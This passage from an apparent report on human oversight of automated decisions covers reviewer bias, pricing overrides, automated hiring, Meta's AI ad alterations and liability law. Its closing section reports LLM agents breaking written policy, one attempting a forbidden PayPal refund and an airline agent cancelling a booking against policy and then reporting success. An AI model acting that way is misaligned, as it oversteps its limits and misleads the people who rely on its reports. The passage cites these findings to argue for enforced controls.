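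Participants also had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, because the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%). A bank that rewards its reviewers for profitable loans gives them the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

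HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory study in which participants' choices similarly mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose first without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. One intervention reduced the bias by 13%, which is useful but leaves most of it in place.

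### Overrides that lost money

Laboratory tasks are short, and participants have little experience of them. Businesses have also studied their own experienced staff, with real money at stake.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts, where merchants could override the software's recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing. They lowered it for mature and declining products. A plausible reason is that years of sales records give the software most of the information it needs about older products, while merchants may have heard something useful about newer ones.

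Experienced managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, often rejected good advice from pricing software. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then gave it to its country managers but let them set the final prices. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of Zara's own stores followed the recommendations 61.0% of the time and franchise managers 46.4%, according to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023).

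Zara's managers mostly cut prices too early. The software's median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%. As they had before the software was introduced, they marked products down when stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. The managers' pay also rose with revenue, so self-interest does not explain the early cuts. They could see how much stock was unsold but not how much revenue a price cut would lose.

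Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. In Zara's own stores, each additional price to set increased the chance that a manager would depart from the software's recommendation by 6.8%. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set. An overworked reviewer may fall back on habit or defer to the software, and a business can't assume the reviewer will do whichever is safer.

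Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not randomly block overrides, so their study is better evidence of why managers deviated than of what each deviation cost. Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, did block overrides at random. Its prices are set by algorithms, which category managers can override with deeper discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that the researchers ran there without telling the managers. Three of the four researchers were from Zalando.

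In the first, they ranked the managers' proposed discounts by comparing their predicted profit margins with those of the algorithm's prices. They then took the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of those discounts for 15 days. Prices on the products with blocked discounts rose by 30% and revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase was probably so large because these products earned little at the discounted prices, and some groups of them made a loss.

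Part of the problem was that managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. A manager responsible for tens of thousands of products can hardly set each discount country by country.

Inconsistent human decisions also reduce profit. Salespeople at an aluminium retailer quote prices to other businesses order by order. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built a model of each salesperson from that person's past quotes, then showed the salesperson the model's price in real time. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than on quotes without the model's price. Although the model lacked some of the salesperson's knowledge, it did better because it applied that person's own pricing policy the same way every day.

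### Overrides that helped

Zalando's second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. For a random selection of these products, the researchers blocked every override, regardless of its predicted quality. Among products with an override, this reduced revenue by 38% but did not significantly change profit. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, so those discounts had been making money. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit again, but this time the effect was too uncertain to rule out chance.

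The good overrides probably drew on information about fashion that managers had and the algorithm didn't. A category manager who follows men's outdoor clothing may notice a jacket going out of style before it shows up in the sales figures. Zalando's existing forecasts could also predict roughly which overrides would work.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer reached a similar result in the aluminium study. They estimated that the model would earn more on most quotes, but salespeople would earn more on unusual or complex ones. They designed a second model to send each quote to whichever was likely to earn more. In simulations, this approach earned significantly more than either the model or the salespeople alone, although the retailer did not test it on real orders. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, orders from new customers also benefit when a person is involved.

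People can also contribute earlier in the process. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the car parts retailer could let its buyers choose which products to stock and let the algorithm allocate them to stores. The buyers would then use their knowledge without having to second-guess thousands of calculations.

All these studies measure success by the seller's revenue or profit. When Zalando blocked the weaker discounts, its profit rose, but shoppers faced prices 30% higher. Reviews meant to protect customers need a different measure, such as how many borrowers fall behind on payments. The pricing studies show when people know more than software, but not whether they will use that knowledge to benefit customers.

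### Employers who believed they had human review

Experiments usually ensure that a person looks at each case, but in practice the review may not happen. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards such decisions require.

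Most of the employers thought they were using the software only to support decisions. They required hiring managers to check candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose who advanced to the next stage. But managers with many applications concentrated on the top of the list. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, software alone rejected the red candidates, although a person chose among the green ones.

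High application volumes make it hard for a person to review every candidate. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At four minutes each, reading them all would take 667 hours, and 99% of that time would go to people the company won't hire. In a survey of 1,000 recruitment professionals by the screening company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

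The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. It examined their procedures, not outcomes, so its evidence doesn't show how many good candidates lost out. If the volunteers were more confident about their compliance than other employers, the problem may be more common elsewhere.

People use scores similarly in hiring and marketing. A salesperson who calls only the leads scoring above 70 treats a low score much as the hiring manager treats a red one. A bank that checks the customers its software selected for a higher credit limit, but not those it passed over, has the same gap in its review. Like the employers, the bank could sincerely describe its software as decision support.

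The comparison with hiring is weaker for ordinary advertising, which rarely involves a significant decision and so rarely needs a reviewer. Marketing is also harder to check, because customers whom the software passes over may never know there was an offer. Job candidates usually learn that they were rejected, and the ICO found that many employers already had procedures for contesting a rejection. The recruitment findings are therefore most useful to businesses that make or invite offers of credit, insurance or housing.

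### Can a duty to review make bad software acceptable?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such policies can do harm. Lawmakers let an agency use software that people distrust on condition that a human reviewer oversees the results. If the reviewer can't reliably correct the software, the condition does little to reduce harm from the software, but it makes the software look safe, so the agency faces fewer questions about whether to use it at all. The agency can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

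Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin case, State v. Loomis. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it didn't determine their sentences. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless unless it can change a sentence, and that if it can, all the court's worries about error apply.

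A lender would be in the same position if it said its credit model was too unreliable to act alone but acceptable with a reviewer. If the model is poor, the better remedy is to improve it or stop using it. The EDPS agrees that adding a person doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't escape by going elsewhere, but says that much of the analysis also applies outside government. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they start, so the argument doesn't support leaving software unsupervised. A business has no electorate to consult, but it can test its reviewers before relying on them.

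#### Better training and incentives

Reviewers may do badly because businesses don't prepare them well. In the European experiment, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

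According to Green, training can reduce some automation bias but not eliminate it. A more promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. This takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the whole case, but it makes it harder to approve a result without thinking.

Zara's experience suggests that financial incentives alone won't solve the problem, since its managers already earned more when revenue rose. Showing them the revenue measure that the software was maximising had no significant effect on its own. When Zara added a reference point for comparison, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often. This helps when the software is right, but it doesn't show that the managers became better at noticing when it was wrong, which they would need to do to act as a safeguard.

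#### Review of selected cases

It would be better for people to review only the cases where they are likely to help. The Zalando and aluminium studies suggest that software can identify some of these in advance. In a study of credit lending, HIIG, a German research institute, concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

This answers part of Green's argument, because a business can test whether its reviewers improve the cases it sends them. But Zalando selected overrides by predicted profit. A bank that did the same would catch loans likely to lose money but miss a profitable loan to someone who can repay it only by skipping meals. To catch such loans, the bank would have to select cases by the risk to the customer. It would also need to check some cases at random to find mistakes in those its selection rule leaves out.

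#### A person who can answer questions

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve people. Someone refused credit may want to explain that they missed payments because they were in hospital, and to hear the reason for the refusal from a person who has listened. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and accepts that decisions involving ethical judgement or unusual circumstances need human discretion. A bank could reasonably keep a person available for such conversations even if the final decisions were no more accurate.

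Human intervention on request would be enough for this, without a person reviewing every decision. However, Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for intervention.

Such conversations may even make some decisions more accurate. If the customer gives the employee information the software lacked, the employee can improve the decision, provided she can correct the record of the missed payments and change the result.

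## Who answers when an automated decision does harm

When an automated decision does harm, asking who is accountable can mean any of four questions:

- Who can explain why the decision came out as it did?
- Who can correct it?
- Who pays for the loss?
- Who deserves blame, because they acted badly or carelessly?

The business that must pay for an automated decision, or that can reverse it, often does not explain how it was made. In Moffatt, Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false statement but gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The lender in SCHUFA could have reversed its refusal of a loan, but it could not have explained the credit score behind it.

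A business may also have to correct something even when it is not to blame. In CHS Tour Services (C-435/11), a 2013 case before the EU's Court of Justice, a travel agency stated in its brochure that certain hotels took bookings only through the agency. The hotels had agreed to this but then broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. The court held that a misleading advertisement can be unlawful even if the trader took proper care.

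An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody has to explain it, correct it or pay for it. Although philosophers have mostly argued about blame, this definition leaves it out because a customer can get an explanation, a new decision and her money back even if nobody did wrong.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has four steps:

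1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. An ordinary machine does what its design and its user make it do, so its maker or its user normally meets this condition.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control everything it does.
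4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, nobody meets the condition.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

The third step describes ad delivery quite well, since nobody at Meta or the bicycle shop knows who will see the next advertisement. The weak point is how much a person must be able to predict. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows roughly what the wheel will earn in a year. Similarly, a loan company can know that software designed to find likely borrowers will tend to reach people who badly need money, even if it can't know that the software will target one particular man in debt. As researchers publish more about skewed delivery, it becomes harder for an advertiser to claim that the results were a surprise.

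Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- A culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap means that the people using a system can't understand or explain to others what they did with it.
- A public accountability gap means that officials can't explain their decisions to citizens.
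- An active responsibility gap means that the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

An active responsibility gap can exist without a culpability gap. For example, a marketing manager who never thinks to check who sees her loan advertisements has an active responsibility gap from the first day of the campaign. If the advertisements then do harm, there may be no culpability gap, because she should have checked.

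Compensation is missing from the list, probably because it doesn't depend on the same conditions. Many legal systems make dog owners pay for bites they could not have foreseen, and an insurer pays for accidents it didn't cause. So even if Matthias is right about blame, the law can still decide who pays.

### The reply that people chose to use the system

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can mean asking for reasons, demanding changes, seeking compensation or resenting bad conduct, and that people can direct these responses at different parties. On this account, even if nobody deserves resentment, the other responses still make sense.

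Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap appears only if people allow it, because they decide how to build automated systems, when to use them and who will answer for them. On this view, a business that knowingly uses unpredictable software has accepted the risk of surprises.

This reply seems right for a bicycle shop that installs a chat agent. The shop chose the agent, could have read about its faults and keeps the money from its sales. It is less convincing when many people each make a small choice and none of them chooses the result. For example, an engineer writes a ranking model, a product manager picks a default setting, an agency copies last year's campaign and a marketer presses "publish".

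It also matters who chose to use an AI feature. When a platform turns one on without the advertiser choosing it, Johnson's reasoning puts responsibility on the platform, but the platform's terms may put it on the advertiser.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

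One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators didn't realise that a valve had stuck open, partly because a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

A bank employee who approves 90 credit offers a day is in a similar position. If a borrower can't repay, the file shows which employee approved the offer, but probably not which manager set her quota.

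Guy Hanson of Validity, which sells email marketing software, sees blame moving the other way. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Isn’t Killing Marketing Accountability, It’s Exposing Who Never Had It*, he says marketing teams take the credit when AI does well and blame the vendor when it does badly. He bases this on conversations with clients, so it is hard to say how common it is. Both patterns could easily be true, because a team can blame its vendor internally while the public sees only the advertiser's name.

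In June 2026, an Instagram advertisement for REI, an American outdoor retailer, showed a bicycle with two handlebars. The rider in the original photograph, surnamed Rockwell, didn't know what had happened to the picture. "So why are they AI deep frying the images?" she wrote, TechSpot reports. REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in the feature that altered the image. By then, a Reddit post accusing REI of "using AI slop now" had nearly 960 upvotes, according to PPC Land.

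### A bookstore's altered advertisement

An August 2026 article in Search Engine Journal opens with a bookstore whose advertisement Meta's AI changed after the store's marketing team had approved it. The article doesn't name the store, but the details match the experience of Abigail Hogue, a photographer and marketer who shot a Valentine's Day campaign for a small shop, Quite Literally Books, and later spoke to Business Insider.

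*Meta Is Changing Your Ads With AI* (2026), by the IT outsourcing company 8seneca, is the fullest retelling of Hogue's story. About 12 hours after the campaign went live, friends began sending Hogue screenshots. The text on the products was garbled, and the books looked like knockoffs. She turned off all of Meta's AI enhancements, republished the advertisements and spent hours with customer service, whose staff called the change a "glitch" and a "one-off occurrence". She asked for a refund, which had not arrived by July. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that some friends had accused her of posting "AI slop".

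The accounts suggest who was able to do what:

| | Know about the change | Stop it | Repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, before anyone saw it | Yes | Yes, with a refund and an explanation |
| Hogue | Only once the advertisement was running | Yes, once she knew | Partly, by republishing |
| The bookstore | Probably only through Hogue | Through Hogue | No |
| Viewers | Only if they knew her work | No | No |

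Meta's software had both the approved picture and the altered one, so Meta could have compared them before showing either. It has since started running checks for some customers. Karissa Tuccio, an agency executive, said a bug that switched on AI settings had affected most of her 15 clients on Meta. According to 8seneca, a Meta representative told her that the company had built an internal dashboard to confirm, before launch, that the enhancements were off for big advertisers. Quite Literally Books is not a big advertiser, so that check would not cover it.

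Meta says advertisers must review what the AI produces. A spokesperson also said advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). But the software altered Hogue's pictures after she had finished reviewing, so she couldn't review the change. Meta's answer would be a good one if it had shown her the altered pictures and waited for her to review them.

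Opting out also seems unreliable. The agency Formada Social reported that AI features came back on when it duplicated approved advertisements. Brie Read, who runs the clothing brand Snag Tights, told Glossy that advertisers had to opt out of each feature separately every time they posted. Meta did turn off AI testing for Snag's whole account when Snag asked.

#### Would a check after launch have helped?

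Hanson told Search Engine Journal that the bookstore's process was also at fault, because nobody compared the live advertisement with the approved one. He proposes locking approved material against automated changes or auditing it within 24 hours of launch. A lock would have prevented the problem, but only Meta can make one that works. An audit 24 hours after launch would have come 12 hours after the screenshots.

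An earlier audit might have missed the change, because platforms show different versions to different people. Meta says its creative tests use a small share of showings, and Read put the share at 5% of an advertiser's ads. If one showing in twenty is altered, someone who looks at ten random showings has a 40% chance of seeing an altered one (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and would need to look at 59 for a 95% chance. The advertiser needs a list of every version that ran, which the platform can best supply.

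Hogue had no part in the change, but she did most of the work of correcting it and took some of the blame. The store bore the cost, and the only explanation either of them got was "glitch." If Meta had explained the change and refunded the money, there would have been no accountability gap, even if it was never settled whether anyone at Meta was to blame.

Some changes that AI tools make to ads cost the advertiser money directly. Hutchinson reported in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (November 2026) that Meta's tools had shown customers discount offers even with promotions turned off. The advertiser then has to either honour a discount it never approved or disappoint a customer who saw the offer under the advertiser's name.

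### Who pays when several companies are involved

A customer who loses money will usually claim from the shop, which she knows and has a contract with. The travel agency's case suggests that the shop's good intentions may not help it much. Washington State's law on commercial email, for instance, bars false or misleading subject lines, and Hanson has seen more class actions under it. Generative AI writes many subject lines and optimises them to get emails opened. Nobody has traced a lawsuit to an AI-written line, but a sender would struggle to defend itself by saying that software chose the words.

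#### What the contracts say

Once the shop has paid, it may try to recover the money from its agency, its vendor or the platform. An agency that never checked the settings may have broken its duty of care to the shop. If the agency did check and a feature turned back on automatically, the shop's claim against it is much weaker.

Software vendors commonly cap their liability by contract. Suppose the bicycle shop pays €200 a month for its chat agent, and the contract limits claims to a year's fees. If the agent's false promises cost the shop €10,000, the shop can recover at most €2,400 from the vendor.

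Meta's terms go further. Under the older Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, which Singletracks quotes, advertisers acknowledged that they could choose to use the AI tools at their "sole discretion", and they were responsible for the output. The terms in force since 30 October 2026 place "any and all risks" on advertisers whether or not they chose to use the tools. Rijo points out that a business accepts these terms just by continuing to run advertisements.

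The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Meta has 6 million advertisers, according to an agency executive quoted by 8seneca. If each spent ten minutes a week looking for unwanted changes, the total would be a million hours a week. Meta could save most of that time by leaving its features off until an advertiser asks for them.

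Meta can fairly reply that only the advertiser knows whether a change is misleading. Software can't easily tell, for example, that a book with an altered cover is no longer one the store sells. This is a good reason for advertisers to approve altered pictures, but it doesn't justify holding them responsible for changes they never saw.

These terms don't prevent a customer, a rejected job applicant or a regulator from pursuing Meta.

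#### Joint controllers in the EU

Under data protection law, a shop can be responsible for part of what a platform does. In Fashion ID (C-40/17), decided in July 2019, an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it or have a Facebook account. The Court of Justice held that the shop was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had embedded the button to promote its products. The shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

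The judgment applied the law that preceded the GDPR, but its reasoning has carried over. In its 2021 guidelines on social media targeting, the EDPB treats the advertiser and the platform as joint controllers for selecting an audience and showing it the advertisement, but not for building the profiles the platform already had. Ranking people within the audience falls between these activities, so the advertiser's responsibility for it is uncertain.

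Platforms have also become easier to hold responsible. In Russmedia (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, an unknown person had used a Romanian marketplace to post an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the EU's liability exemption for hosting services to avoid its GDPR duties.

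Article 82 of the GDPR helps people who can't tell which company was at fault. If a shop and a platform are both responsible for unlawful processing that costs a woman €600, she can claim the full amount from either. If the shop pays, it can claim back the platform's share.

#### Discriminatory delivery in US courts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American platforms a defence that European ones lack. It protects them from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Whether it covers ad delivery depends on whether a court sees delivery as publishing the advertiser's content or as the platform's own conduct.

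In Liapes v. Meta, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and gender. A trial court dismissed her case, but a California appeals court revived it in September 2023. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook because the company's own tools had allegedly contributed to the discrimination.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, DC, in February 2025. It alleges that Meta steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public universities towards white users. A judge refused to dismiss the case that July but did not decide whether Meta had discriminated.

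Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), a federal appeals court held that the law protects Facebook's use of an algorithm to rank and recommend other people's posts.

The defence gets weaker when the platform's software makes the advertisement. In Bouck v. Meta, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's generative tools to help create fraudulent advertisements. Taking the allegations as true, the court concluded that Section 230 would not shield Meta if its tools had generated the images and text, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Katten thinks the case could make it easier to sue companies that give advertisers such tools. Even if Meta tells advertisers that the content is theirs, it becomes harder to argue in court that someone else provided the content as Meta's software creates more of it.

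#### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the product was defective. These rules could greatly help claimants when nobody outside the company can inspect the software.

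But they will rarely help with sales and marketing decisions. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and only individuals can claim. The woman could claim if faulty software overheated the electric bicycle's battery and burned down her garage. But if a chat agent misstates the return policy, she loses only money, and the directive's preamble says that purely economic losses, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Quite Literally Books couldn't use the directive either, because it is a business.

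The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims of an unfair price or a wrongful credit refusal still depend on consumer, equality and data protection law.

### Harms the victim cannot see

Hogue's friends noticed the problem within 12 hours because they could see the altered pictures. A woman who never sees a job advertisement has nothing to screenshot and doesn't know which company to ask. If she asked the platform for her personal data, she would probably get a list of her interests, with nothing about the auctions in which an employer's advertisement lost.

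Even with perfect records, a woman who wasn't shown a job advertisement would struggle to prove that skewed delivery was the reason. Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women are eligible to see the advertisement, the budget covers 10,000 people, and 58% of those who see it are men. An even split would have reached 5,000 women, but only 4,200 saw it, so 800 missed it because of the skew. The other 95,000 would have missed it anyway. Each of the 95,800 women who didn't see it has less than a 1% chance of being among the 800, and nothing identifies which women they are. Although the records would be clear evidence that women lost out as a group, they would offer hardly any evidence that a particular woman did.

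US federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they personally suffered a concrete injury. Neuhtah Opiotennione sued several housing companies that had excluded people of her age from their Facebook advertisements. Such deliberate targeting is easier to prove than skewed delivery, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that she could not sue because she had not shown that the exclusion injured her personally. Liapes sued in a California state court, where that federal rule doesn't apply.

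Complaints therefore give a distorted picture of what goes wrong. Hundreds of people will complain to a retailer that runs a picture of a bicycle with two handlebars, but nobody will complain to an employer whose advertisement wasn't shown to 800 women. If both companies judge their software by the number of complaints, the employer will conclude that its software works better than the retailer's.

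Companies also have too little financial incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose that missing the advertisement costs each of the 800 women €50 on average, or €40,000 in total. If one in a hundred finds out and recovers her loss, the companies responsible pay €400, so they have no financial reason to spend €5,000 on preventing the skew. Damages would have to be a hundred times the loss to make up for the claims that are never made. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, the law that Liapes relied on, goes some way towards this by setting minimum damages of $4,000 for each violation, however small the loss.

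Alternatively, someone can look for the harm without waiting for a victim to come forward, as campaign groups did in the Dutch and French cases. This has become a little easier in the EU, where Meta's public ad library breaks down each advertisement's reach by age and gender. An equality body could search it for every mechanic's job advertised this month, including those the woman can't search for because she has never heard of them.

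Such a body may also be able to take the case to court. In Meta Platforms Ireland (C-319/20), the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the GDPR lets member states allow consumer associations to sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from any particular person. In a member state that allows this, an association would not have to find one of the 800 women before suing.

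## How to divide decisions between people and software

Customers complain only about harm they can see, so a business can't rely on complaints to learn which decisions need a person. It can sort its decisions in advance by how seriously each one affects a person, whether the business can reverse the effect, how quickly the decision must be made, and whether anyone would notice a bad result.

A hypothetical online furniture retailer in the EU spends €1,000 a day on advertising, runs 60 new pictures a month and takes 1,000 orders a month, worth €800 on average. Software offers some visitors a discount, and a chatbot handles 6,000 conversations a month. Another 300 customers a month ask to pay in instalments. The retailer lends the money itself, so it makes the credit decisions.

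### Sorting decisions by four questions

The seriousness of a decision comes first because it largely determines whether the law requires a safeguard for each person. Refusing someone credit is a significant decision, unlike choosing which sofa to show them. Seriousness can also vary within one system. A customer can return a cushion if the chatbot gets its colour wrong, but a child could get hurt if the chatbot tells a parent that a bunk bed is safe for a two-year-old. The retailer should therefore sort the chatbot's answers by subject rather than treat them all alike.

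When a decision needs checking depends on how easily it can be reversed. The retailer can withdraw a bad picture within minutes and refund a customer who should have had a discount, so it can check those decisions afterwards. It can't recover money it has spent on clicks, and it can't easily undo a €3,000 loan to someone who is unable to repay it, so it has to check those decisions before acting on them.

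How much time a person has to decide depends on how soon the decision is needed, not on how fast software can make it. Bids in an advertising auction must be placed almost instantly, and a chat customer expects a reply within seconds. Online lenders often answer at once too, but a customer whose sofa will take six weeks to build can probably wait until the next morning for a credit decision.

A retailer can wait for someone to report a problem only if the problem is visible. A customer will notice a broken delivery promise, and overspending shows up on the bill. But a man in debt who sees an advertisement for instalments forty times won't write in about it, and neither will a customer who never got a discount. Someone at the retailer has to look for problems like these.

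Many decisions are easy to assign. Bids are minor, fast and visible, so software can make them within a budget. Credit decisions are serious, hard to reverse and can wait, so a person should make them. Serious decisions that seem to need an instant answer are harder to assign, as when a customer who has just lost her job asks the chatbot whether she can skip a payment. Only the acknowledgement has to be immediate, so the retailer can program the chatbot to pass her question to staff and tell her when they will reply.

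### What each means of oversight can catch

#### Approval before action

A person who approves each item can catch mistakes that no rule covers, such as a generated picture of a sofa with five legs. But the reviewer may miss a pattern across items, such as 60 pictures that are each fine on their own but all show the same kind of family.

Approval also does not work as a safeguard if the software can act without it. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, suggests testing whether a campaign can go live before the reviewer accepts it, and whether a material change sends it back for review. The bookstore's campaign on Meta would have failed the second test.

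#### Limits enforced in software

A spending cap works even when nobody is watching. It also catches human error. MarTech's *What happens when ad spend goes wrong* lists a missed decimal and a lifetime budget entered as a daily one among the most common causes of overspending that its author has seen in agencies.

However, a limit on each decision does not limit the combined cost. If the retailer caps each discount at 10%, software can still give 10% to all 1,000 customers, which would cost €80,000 a month. The retailer therefore also needs a cap on total discounts, say €10,000 a month.

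#### Alerts and a stop control

An alert limits overspending only if someone responds to it quickly. Suppose someone sets the daily advertising budget to €10,000 instead of €1,000, and the platform spends it evenly at about €417 an hour. An alert goes out when spending reaches €1,200. If the marketing manager reacts three hours later, the retailer has spent €2,450. If she is asleep and reacts after seven hours, it has spent about €4,100. A hard cap would have stopped spending at €1,200.

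Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets. These budgets covered the cost of running the agents, not advertising. The cases come from public reports, so they don't show how common overruns are. But in both settings, alerts arrive after the money has been spent.

Once someone notices a fault, a stop control limits the damage, but it doesn't withdraw promises the chatbot has already made. The retailer should be able to stop each function separately, so that a fault in the chatbot doesn't also halt the advertising. It also has to decide what happens to work in progress. Customers who are mid-chat when the manager stops the chatbot need a phone number or a form.

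#### Samples and audits by group

Reading a random sample shows roughly how often common mistakes happen. If someone reads 150 of the month's 6,000 conversations and finds no false statements, the true rate is probably below 2%, which could still mean more than 100 misinformed customers. If only one conversation in a thousand contains a false statement, the sample has a 14% chance of including one. The retailer can improve its chances of finding one by drawing most of the sample from conversations about returns, delivery dates and credit, but the sample then no longer gives an estimate of the overall rate.

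An audit by group can find discrimination only if it covers enough cases. Suppose that in one month the retailer approves credit for 70% of 150 men and 60% of 150 women. The Z test used earlier for job advertisements gives 1.8, so the gap could be due to chance. If the percentages stay the same for three months, with 450 men and 450 women, Z rises to 3.1 and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A quarterly audit therefore suits this retailer better than a monthly one. The audit still can't show why the gap exists or which women the retailer should have approved.

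#### Logs and a named owner

The retailer needs a log to work out what happened after a mistake, though the log won't prevent one. A useful chatbot log includes the whole conversation and the returns policy the chatbot had at the time. If the log contains only the reply, nobody can tell whether the chatbot failed to follow the policy or someone had given it the wrong one.

Someone needs to be responsible for using all of these methods. That person should have time set aside for the work, a deputy to cover holidays, and authority to stop a campaign without first asking the sales director. Otherwise, alerts will go to a shared inbox and everyone will assume someone else is reading them.

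### Why an instruction to stay within budget is not a limit

Suppose the retailer tells its advertising agent to spend no more than €1,000 a day. The model processes this instruction along with the campaign brief, last week's results and perhaps an email from a supplier. It will usually comply, but if it adds up the day's spending wrongly or gives more weight to a line about the importance of the holiday weekend, it can make a purchase that exceeds the limit.

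With an enforced limit, separate software checks each purchase and refuses any that would take the total above €1,000, regardless of the model's output. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on prompts alone "Pretty Please" enforcement.

Software checks can stop an AI customer service agent from breaking rules it was given in its instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account for an order paid for by credit card. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send the money to PayPal. When the researchers added software that compared the refund with the payment on record, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

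In tests, Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Enforcing the rules raised both to 100%, and the agents completed slightly more tasks. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. But even at 99% compliance, a retailer with 6,000 conversations a month would have 60 violations each month.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that software-enforced rules reduced but did not eliminate policy violations by an agent using a small open model. In a simulated shop, the share of the agent's record-changing actions that broke the written policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

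Relying on an AI agent's own report is a poor substitute for enforcing policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of an airline AI agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without producing an error message. In one kind of failure, the agent cancelled a booking against policy, the booking system accepted the command, and the agent could then report success.

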